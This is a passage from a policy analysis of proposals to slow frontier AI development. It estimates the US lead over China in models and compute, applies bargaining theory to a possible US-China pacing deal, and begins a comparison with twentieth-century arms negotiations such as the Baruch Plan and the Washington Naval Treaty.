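All of these plans allow holding China back, but at different times. Amodei would do it before, during and probably after the negotiations. Goldstein and Salib would make it depend on China's answer. The AI Futures Project would save its harshest measures until after a refusal, but it does not propose lifting the existing chip controls during the talks.

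The biggest difference is over whether China should be allowed to catch up. For Amodei, a deal that let China catch up would give up much of what the lead is meant to protect. The AI Futures Project worries more about any one country or company getting far ahead, and would let China and others reach the frontier as long as they could all see what the others were doing. Someone who agrees with Amodei about the Chinese government could reasonably reject Plan A even if inspections worked perfectly.

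The plans also leave America in different positions if China refuses. Pausing first would have used up the most lead, perhaps a year, but would have given researchers that time to work on safety and security. Amodei's slowdown would have used less of the lead and given them less time. Goldstein and Salib's route need not use any of the lead before China agrees, but the threat alone would not give researchers extra time.

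## How long the American lead is and how much delay it can buy

All these plans either use up the American lead or rely on it as a threat, so they depend on how long it is. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in, and the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety work.

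### The lead in months

Evaluators usually measure the lead by giving many models the same tests, finding the American model that performs most like a new Chinese one, and counting the months between their release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, combines the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

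CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been 4 months behind the best closed ones since January.

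People often use that second comparison to measure China's position, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But it may make China look further behind than it is. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed, and a comparison of open models would miss those.

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that recent open-weight models perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier on hacking. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, using the newer GLM-5.3, puts the hacking gap at six to seven months. There is no clear trend in the lead. The UK AISI figures suggest that it is shrinking, but Epoch AI's general measure of the gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May.

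The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a broader range of 3 to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026). That range fairly reflects how uncertain these measurements are.

### Why some estimates are much lower

One reason is that many tests are now so easy that they no longer separate the best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Those scores would be hard to reconcile with Z.ai's description of GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding.

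*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, but can't easily do this with private ones. The private tests may also measure different skills. They are still probably the better guide, so the upper half of the usual range is more likely than the lower half.

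Newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage, and these figures have been very small. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, also a record low. These are differences in scores, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On a test where every good model scores near the maximum, a gap of 3% could represent a great deal of work.

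After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12.

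A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. The institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes ran only a few tests and did not estimate the American lead in months. But if leverage depends on what worries Beijing's security officials, these results matter more than a ranking of general chatbots.

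Release dates can also mislead. A forum post titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026) first compares release dates and estimates a gap of under two months. It then notes that Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. Adjusting for this raises the estimate to about six months.

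American developers' lead in internal models determines how much they can slow down and still stay ahead, because companies use those models to automate their research. But Beijing will mostly judge the lead from what it can see, so it may think the lead is smaller than it is.

### The advantage in compute

The estimates for compute vary even more, mainly because they count different things. Parrack's ratio of nine to one is near the top of the range for total computing power. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and the rest of the world outside the United States has about 10%, which leaves the United States with about five times as much as China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to put China's share at about 11%, but measures it in gigawatts of power. Two countries with the same power supply can have very different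 amounts of compute if one has less efficient chips.

Comparisons between companies show larger gaps. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap in new chip production looks wider still. Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But besides Huawei's chips, Chinese developers use chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad.

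None of these ratios can be reliably converted into months. American developers have had several times as much compute as Chinese developers but have led by only a few months. One explanation is that chips take time to have an effect, since a company has to install them and then train a model. Another is that Chinese developers make up for a shortage of compute by copying.

### What controls, smuggling and distillation do to the lead

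Export controls make compute scarcer and more expensive in China. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60% more for it than they would without sanctions. They reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Together, these figures imply that they bought less than a sixth as much compute as American companies did. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Chinese companies have a reason to say this because they want those chips, but it contradicts the official line that the controls are futile.

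Smuggling undoes some of this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department in November closed the loophole that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. The department also required licenses for five countries where the risk of diversion is high and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

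Rhodium estimated how American policy could change the compute gap by 2030. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they use abroad. In its first scenario, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers. In the second, Washington enforces controls on smuggling and remote access, and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

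| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement would have a large effect as early as 2027, when the gap would otherwise be about six- or sevenfold. That timing fits Amodei's view that the next few years matter most. By 2030 the size of the gap would depend at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Strict controls with rapid Chinese progress would leave the same fivefold gap as a permissive policy with slow progress.

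These scenarios give some support to Anthropic's claim about a lead of 12 to 24 months, because they show that enforcement could greatly widen the compute gap, but they do not show that the lead in models would follow. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act on both compute and distillation, and it does not explain how it arrived at those numbers. The lower figure is plausible, since Epoch AI found a gap as wide as 14 months at one point after 2023, but 24 months would be far longer than any gap in Epoch AI's data.

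Distillation has a different effect from a chip shortage, because its value depends on how good the American models are. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on. A former ByteDance researcher said it saved them from investing in their own training data.

The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. It did much better on general benchmarks than at developing attacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A model trained this way may learn little beyond what those answers cover. But *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a forum post, argues that copying from Claude is clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Kimi K3 is also much larger than earlier Chinese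 models, and a preliminary estimate puts its score in Epoch AI's index exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

### Would slowing American companies also slow China?

The AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms and models to steal. No one has directly measured how much of China's progress depends on American work.

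Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead and slows to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 24 months, by which time the United States has delayed its own progress by 12 months.

Suppose that 40% of China's progress depends on following American work. When American companies halve their speed, China loses half of that 40% and runs at 80% of its previous speed. It then closes the gap by only 0.3 months each month, so the lead lasts 40 months and allows 20 months of delay.

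More generally, if *d* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, the delay equals the lead divided by (1 − *d*). The total delay still doesn't depend on how sharply American companies slow down.

This formula helps to reconcile two of the AI Futures Project's estimates. The group puts the raw lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. These estimates can both be right if between one third and two thirds of China's progress depends on America, a range that includes the 40% in the example. The group does not give such a share itself, and its one-year figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

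The dependence would probably change over time. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time after a slowdown began, so it might not affect them until later. As they got close to the frontier, they would have less left to copy and would have to do more of the research themselves. Catching up would then be easier than overtaking, so the end of the lead would be less abrupt than the example suggests. But Beijing might see an American slowdown as an opportunity and put more money and chips into its best companies, which could cancel some or all of the slowdown's effect on them.

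In this example, blocking distillation and theft would let America go slowly for much longer than a bigger head start would. If American companies could prevent all copying, and Chinese developers could not replace it with their own work, China would run at 0.6 of its original speed whatever America did. American companies could then slow to 0.6 without losing any of their lead. If they slowed to 0.5, a 12-month lead would last ten years. Chinese developers would in fact replace much of what they had copied, and nobody can expect speeds to stay constant for ten years. But the example shows why Amodei puts so much weight on holding China back, because China's speed affects how long America can go slowly even more than the size of the initial lead does.

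### Delay or leverage

The example so far assumes that America uses its whole lead. If American negotiators want to keep six months of a 12-month lead, the delay halves, from 12 months to 6 or from 20 months to 10. The table shows the same calculation for a six-month lead, which is roughly today's, and for the top of Anthropic's range.

| Lead at the start | Delay if China is independent | Delay if 40% of China's progress depends on America | The same two delays with six months kept in hand |
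|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 0 and 0 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20 months | 6 and 10 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 40 months | 18 and 30 months |

With today's lead, the United States could not get Amodei's extra year even by using up all of it, unless at least half of China's progress depends on America. If it kept six months of that lead for bargaining, it could hardly slow down at all. With a 12-month lead, it could take the extra year or keep a reserve, but not both. Only a lead near the top of Anthropic's range would comfortably allow both a year's delay and a strong position in the talks.

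Keeping part of the lead in reserve eases the conflict between delay and leverage, but it also gives negotiators an earlier deadline. In the example with a 12-month lead, American companies going at half speed would be down to their six-month reserve after 12 months, or after 20 if China is partly dependent on them.

The advantage in compute makes the conflict less severe. A slowdown uses up the lead in models, but American companies would still have their data centers and could keep adding to them. A threat to return to full speed would therefore keep some of its force, but carrying it out would take longer than using a lead in finished models, because the companies would first have to do the research and training they had put off. The threat would also depend on the export controls continuing to work throughout the slowdown.

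The US might benefit more from using its lead to slow down later. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is more valuable when AI is more capable, because the risks are higher and the models can help with safety research. Simple limits on research compute would add most of the extra time while AI is less capable. Waiting would also keep the lead available for bargaining. But Chinese spies could steal a model and erase the lead before it is used, or the government could fail to recognize the right moment to slow down.

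### How much delay a waiting period would bring

Actual rules are less direct than the example, which assumes that companies can choose to go at half speed. Amodei's main suggestion in November was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what this and two smaller steps would achieve.

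| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third step, delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because researchers can keep experimenting and finding better methods while they wait, then use what they learn when training starts.

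Both waiting periods have a larger effect on the later milestone, probably because waiting slows a company more as AI models do more of its research. The company has to keep using an older model for that research while a better one goes unused. The group made the related point in August that a nine-month version of the rule would slow progress most if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast. Someone who expects it to be slow should therefore have less reason to object, since the rule would then cause little delay.

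These are medians from wide distributions, so the real delays could be much shorter or longer. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could release many small improvements without triggering the waiting period. The 14-day estimate assumes that the company keeps to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its research, but Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment. All of these estimates rely on a model of how AI will speed up AI research. That speedup has not fully happened anywhere, so there is little data to check the model against.

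If the medians are about right, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would fit within the current lead. Even if China did not slow down at all, America would give up at most about five months by the later milestone, which is most of a six-month lead and more than a four-month one. Those five months are also less than half of the extra year that Amodei gives as his minimum. To get the rest, regulators would have to make the waiting period much longer, as he would allow, and the United States would need a longer lead or an agreement with China.

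## When a lead gives bargaining power and when it does not

At its present size, the American lead would allow a few months of safety work. Amodei's argument also requires that the lead help the US get better terms from China, which is a claim more about bargaining than about AI. Research on bargaining by economists and political scientists since the middle of the last century supports part of that claim, but it also suggests that a leader who slows down gives up some of the advantage.

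### What a lead changes in a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He began with their no-deal outcomes, meaning what each would have if they did not cooperate. The gain they can divide is whatever a deal adds to those outcomes.

Nash required three things of a solution. No other available deal may be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And removing deals they would not have chosen must not change their choice. He proved that the only rule that meets all three requirements is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains. When the two can pay each other in something like money, they split the gain equally.

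Suppose a deal on AI is worth 10 in total, and that without it the United States could expect 4 and China 2. If they split the gain of 4 equally, the United States ends up with 6 and China with 4. Now suppose a longer American lead shifts the no-deal outcomes to 5 and 1. With the same equal split, the United States gets 7 and China gets 3, but the gain from agreeing is still 4.

So in this example, a longer lead improves America's terms without giving either country more reason to make a deal. That reason has to come from something else, which counts against Bessent's remark that Beijing wanted to talk because of the American lead.

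A danger that threatens both countries can increase what they gain from agreeing. If uncontrolled AI development would leave each of them worse off by 1, the no-deal outcomes fall from 5 and 1 to 4 and 0, and the combined gain from agreeing rises from 4 to 6.

| | No-deal outcomes (US, China) | Gain from agreeing | Result of the deal (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lead | 4 and 2 | 4 | 6 and 4 |
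| Longer lead | 5 and 1 | 4 | 7 and 3 |
| Longer lead, and a danger that costs each country 1 | 4 and 0 | 6 | 7 and 3 |
| Longer lead, and a danger that costs the US 3 and China 1 | 2 and 0 | 8 | 6 and 4 |

The last row is a problem for Amodei. If the United States fears a failure to agree more than China does, it gets worse terms, and in this example that cancels the entire gain from the longer lead. Amodei tells the public that AI at full speed could end in catastrophe. A negotiator who shared his view would badly want a deal, and the Chinese side would know it. President Trump dismisses the danger, which would give him a stronger bargaining position in this respect, but he also has less reason to negotiate.

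These numbers only illustrate the logic, since nobody can put safety and national power on a common scale. Nash also assumed that the bargainers were equally skilled and knew each other's preferences, and that neither could affect the other without consent. The last assumption fails here, because Washington can restrict China's access to chips without Beijing's consent. Nash extended the theory to situations in which threats matter in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

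By the same arithmetic, export controls improve the terms of a deal for the United States only if the deal would lift them. With the shorter lead, the no-deal outcomes are 4 and 2. Suppose that tougher controls would lower China's outcome by 1. If a deal would lift them, only China's no-deal outcome falls, and the United States gets 6.5 from the deal instead of 6. If the controls would stay in place either way, China loses 1 with or without a deal, the deal's total value falls to 9, and the United States gets 6, as before. Permanent controls may still be worth having because they hold China back, which is Amodei's reason for wanting them. But the bargaining argument favors Goldstein and Salib's proposal to use throttling as something to trade.

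### Why countries miss deals that both would prefer

In Nash's model, bargainers always reach a deal when one is possible, but governments often fail to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined the most destructive such failure, war. War harms both sides, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon wanted to know what stops rational leaders from finding it.

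Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states fail to reach a deal. The first is that leaders have private information about their own strength and determination, and a reason to exaggerate both. The second is a commitment problem, in which one side expects the other to break the deal later.

He was less persuaded by a third possibility, that some things cannot be divided. First place in AI seems indivisible, since only one country can hold it. But countries can nearly always add something else to the bargain. China might accept second place in models for a time in return for chips, access to research or a schedule for catching up. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too, because both sides would always prefer some agreement to fighting if they could trust each other to keep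 it.

Powell traces this way of thinking back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 treated most conflicts as bargaining situations. Schelling also stressed that a threat needs an assurance. A gunman who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" gives his victim no reason to stop if the victim expects him to shoot anyway.

Together, these ideas suggest four conditions for an American lead to give leverage over China. Chinese leaders have to believe that the lead is real, that the United States will use it if talks fail, and that it won't if talks succeed. They also have to prefer the deal to waiting. If the United States slows itself down, its position on all four conditions changes.

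### Whether China would believe the lead and the threat

Fearon's example of private information is the run-up to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

American AI companies have much the same difficulty with their unreleased models. A company's claim that its secret model is very powerful proves little, especially when the company is about to sell shares. Releasing the model would prove the claim, but it would also let Chinese developers distill the model. Test results from government institutes, like those on Kimi K3's hacking skills, are a better way to show the lead.

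A slowdown makes the lead harder to see. If companies hold models back for longer, Beijing sees less of what the models can do and might conclude that the companies have run into technical trouble. The advantage in compute is easier to demonstrate because satellites can photograph large data centers. It also lasts through a slowdown, so it is probably the better asset to bargain with.

The obvious way to use the lead is to threaten a return to full speed. Amodei would be reluctant to carry out the threat, but the decision would not be his. Each company would worry that its rivals were about to speed up, and the president never wanted them to slow down, so Chinese leaders should find it easy to believe that American restraint could end.

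It is unclear how much an American threat to speed up AI development would frighten China. If a large part of Chinese progress depends on following American work, Chinese developers will also speed up when American companies do. China would fall further behind, but by less than the American speedup alone suggests. The threat would be much stronger if the United States had first made distillation and theft difficult.

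### Whether China would do better to wait

Suppose that without a deal, the United States would get 5 and China 1 today, and each would get 3 once the American lead has run out. China would get 3 from a deal now and 5 from a deal later, so it should settle now only if it expects the delay to do it more harm than the 2 it would gain. If American companies kept their lead, a later deal would be no better for China than one made now.

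A lead with a known end date is worth less in negotiations than its current size suggests, because the other side can plan for its end. Amodei announced the end date himself when he limited the slowdown to the length of the lead. That limit creates a deadline, but it arrives when China has caught up and an American threat to speed up again is weakest.

Slowing down also makes a deal less urgent. If pacing makes AI safer for a year or two, China bears less risk during that time whether or not it has agreed to anything. That would be a success for safety, but it would weaken the shared danger that made a deal attractive.

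Waiting also has disadvantages for China. Export controls might hurt it more each year, and it could not be sure that American companies would keep to their slower pace. Washington could make waiting less attractive by announcing in advance that the slowdown would continue past a certain date only if China had begun to slow down too, and by setting that date while America was still well ahead. This is another reason to keep part of the lead in reserve.

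### The promise that America would have to make

The United States would also have to convince China that it would not use its lead after a deal. Anthropic made this harder in May by describing a limited window in which to "lock in that lead". To bargain with its lead, a country must be willing to stop exploiting it, and a country that plans to lock it in has other intentions.

More openness would help only if China liked what it learned. Powell points out that Britain became surer of war with Germany as it came to understand that Hitler wanted more than Britain would ever concede. If closer contact with American officials convinced Beijing that they meant to keep China behind for good, talks would end sooner.

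Even complete sincerity would not be enough, because of the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, a country that is about to become much stronger would like to promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The other country knows this and may prefer to act while it still can.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose the United States and China divide benefits worth 10 a year for five years. If China acts now to disrupt American AI, it can expect 4 a year minus a one-time loss of 5, for a total of 15. The United States can expect 6 a year minus the same loss, for a total of 25. Both would do better if they peacefully agreed to the same 6 and 4 a year, which would give the United States 30 and China 20.

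But suppose that AI is about to widen the gap, and that from the second year America can hold China to 1 a year. Then even if America gives China the whole 10 in the first year, China can count on only 14 over the five years, and it does better by acting. Both countries would have preferred the peaceful division, but America has no way to bind itself to it for years two to five.

If the gap widened more gradually, China could still expect 3 in the second year, 2 in the third and 1 in each of the last two. With the same first-year concession, it could expect a total of 17, which is better than the 15 from acting. Powell's main finding is that, quite generally, bargaining breaks down when shifts in power are both large and rapid, because immediate concessions cannot make up for what the weaker side expects to lose later.

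This gives Amodei a better argument for pacing than the one about leverage. If American companies hold back recursive self-improvement, the balance of power shifts more slowly, and a deal that China can trust becomes easier to find. The measures to widen the lead have the opposite effect. Whether his plan as a whole eases or worsens the commitment problem depends on which effect is larger, a question he does not discuss.

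China would have the same difficulty if it were catching up, because it could not bind itself to stay moderate after drawing level. As the American lead shrank, the United States would have the most to lose by waiting. American leaders might be tempted to return to full speed, or to sabotage Chinese projects as in the AI Futures Project's Plan B, just before the lead disappeared.

Powell's finding also covers bargaining over things that affect future power, and a pacing deal would be a very clear example. If China slowed down and America secretly did not, China would be in a weaker position to object afterwards. A common remedy is to start small and build trust through repeated dealings. Fearon shows where this fails. He describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If a single betrayal can destroy one side, the chance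 to retaliate later does not protect it. An agreement that limits how much either side could gain by cheating before the other noticed would offer more protection than a long record of good behavior.

### A closing window and Taiwan

Fearon's weaker country may go to war while it still has a chance. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his two mechanisms to AI and concludes that they create a significant risk of war shortly before one state develops superintelligence. It treats commitment problems as the more important mechanism.

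Bauschard cites a warning from a March 2025 report by FP Analytics. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), it might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window".

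Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. A war or blockade that stopped them would slow AI development more in the United States than in China. Export controls, though meant to make America safer, increase this difference, because China loses less from a halt in production if it already can't buy the best chips.

An attack would still do China enormous harm. China might lose the war, it would face the United States and probably Japan, and its own industries depend on Taiwanese chips. In Fearon's model, an attack makes sense only if China expects a very large and sudden loss of power and sees no less harmful way to prevent it. A lead of four to eight months does not fit that description. Stealing a model or sabotaging a data center would harm China much less than a war, so China would probably try those first.

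The risk would grow if Chinese leaders came to share Amodei's view of what a lead in AI can do. That same belief would also give America leverage, so American negotiators cannot simply make China as worried as possible. They would have to offer it a way out at the same time.

### What China can withhold

China can also make things worse for the United States if the two countries fail to agree. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electric motors, missiles and drones. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay published by the University of California, San Diego, puts China's share of global supply at roughly 70%.

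In the example with the longer lead, suppose that such restrictions would lower the United States' no-deal outcome from 5 to 4, leave China's at 1, and end if the two countries made a deal. The United States would then get 6.5 from a deal instead of 7, and China would get 3.5 instead of 3. China would regain half of what it lost to the longer lead without improving its AI models.

Amodei wants to deny China the hardware it needs to use its AI talent, and China can likewise deny American manufacturers what they need. Each country would then have reason to hesitate before tightening its restrictions, which makes the American threat to do so less believable.

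The essay uses a framework from William Norris, a specialist in economic statecraft, to judge when such pressure works. The country applying it must need the trade less than its target does, and the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. The demand must also be small enough for the target to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it considers essential to its survival.

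The essay concludes that American trade measures against China have met none of these conditions. That is too sweeping for advanced AI chips, because Chinese developers have not found a full replacement for Nvidia's products. But substitutes tend to appear with time in both countries. China is building chip factories, and the United States can open mines and refineries. Each country's pressure on the other will therefore probably work best in the next few years.

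The condition that China be able to accept the demands without giving up too much is harder to get around. China would lose almost nothing by agreeing not to use AI to make biological weapons, but it would lose a great deal under a deal that left it permanently behind in a technology it considers vital. Norris's framework implies that more pressure would not bring Beijing to accept such a deal. The United States may have enough leverage to get a narrow agreement that China already half wants, but far too little for the agreement on pacing that Amodei needs.

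### Who owns the lead

Bargaining theory usually treats a country as a single decision-maker, but private companies hold the American lead in AI, and the government would negotiate with China.

Washington has shown that it can hold the companies back. After forcing Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, it restricted access to OpenAI's too, as Parekh recounts. It has less power to make them go faster. A promise to China that American companies will slow down would need a law or an order behind it, because competition would otherwise push them to break it. A threat to speed up would not need one, because competition would already push the companies to do so.

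The companies can also give up the lead on their own. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of [its] commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If several companies did this together, the government would lose something it could have traded, and China would have given nothing in return. Amodei wants the government to support coordination among the companies, but he does not propose linking that coordination to the talks with Beijing.

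China has less trouble on this point. The China Focus essay estimates that perhaps two dozen organizations are at the frontier across both countries, and says governments could summon their chief executives by name. It argues that this makes AI easier to govern than trade, where tens of thousands of exporters could find ways around the rules. The argument is stronger for Beijing than for Washington, because an American company can sue its government. It will weaken everywhere as more developers build on open models.

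Shultz thinks the founder of a tech company should not make diplomatic recommendations for the United States. That seems too strict, since anyone may suggest a foreign policy. Dave Karpf raises a more serious objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he answers the title's question with "Not Dario Amodei". Karpf, who has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos, believes Amodei is sincere. But he argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise any part that got in the company's way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In a newsletter post on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

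Karpf applies this to the embedded evaluators. Supervisors inside banks have power because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have neither advantage. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, Karpf expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If Anthropic's backers pay them equally well, they are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and its client Enron.

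Karpf overstates the case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In September, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed legislation. But Karpf's doubts about voluntary evaluation matter for negotiations with China. If American critics do not trust evaluators who depend on the company they examine, Beijing has no reason to accept those evaluators' word that American companies have slowed down.

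Amodei has a further conflict of interest that Karpf does not mention. Easing export controls is among the most valuable things Washington could offer China, and it would also help Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei may oppose it solely because he fears the Chinese government. Even so, a president who wanted to make that trade would need advice from people whose companies would not lose by it.

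## Four earlier arms negotiations and what the leader's advantage achieved

In theory, a lead gives leverage only if the rival believes both the leader's threat and its promise, and has nothing to gain by waiting. The United States negotiated over arms several times in the twentieth century while it held an advantage or was threatening to acquire one. Four well-known cases show what the leader offered and how the rival responded, though they cannot establish how often a lead produces an agreement.

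### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international agency would control atomic energy and carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs and reveal its nuclear secrets, according to *International atom control urged*, an American account of the plan.

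America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviet draft allowed three months for this and kept the veto. Each country was asking the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while America still had bombs, and America would have had to disarm before inspectors had checked anything.

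The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on documents from Stalin's files. In October 1946 Stalin's foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. A scientific adviser had warned him that month that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies.

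Holloway does not take the Soviet counterproposal as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to deny the United States any political gains from its monopoly. A reasonable-sounding counterproposal served that purpose. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, on 30 December. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the United States had continued to develop its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

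*International atom control urged* points to the Soviet side's failure to provide for inspection or enforcement. Some contemporaries also blamed Baruch. Time's *The Inflexibles* said that he seemed to treat the slightest change as an outrage, and that most of the commission opposed his demand for an immediate vote. Holloway's evidence suggests that a more flexible negotiator would also have failed, although Gromyko's recollection came very late and nobody made Stalin a better offer.

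The American atomic monopoly brought the Soviet Union into talks, but Stalin took part while building his own bomb. That is a reason for caution about Scott Bessent's claim that the American lead in AI explains Beijing's interest in talking, because a country that is behind can use negotiations to stall until it catches up.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Japan accepted a lower limit than the United States and Britain on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), the most important weapons of the day. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) set long-term limits on the total tonnage of these ships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3.

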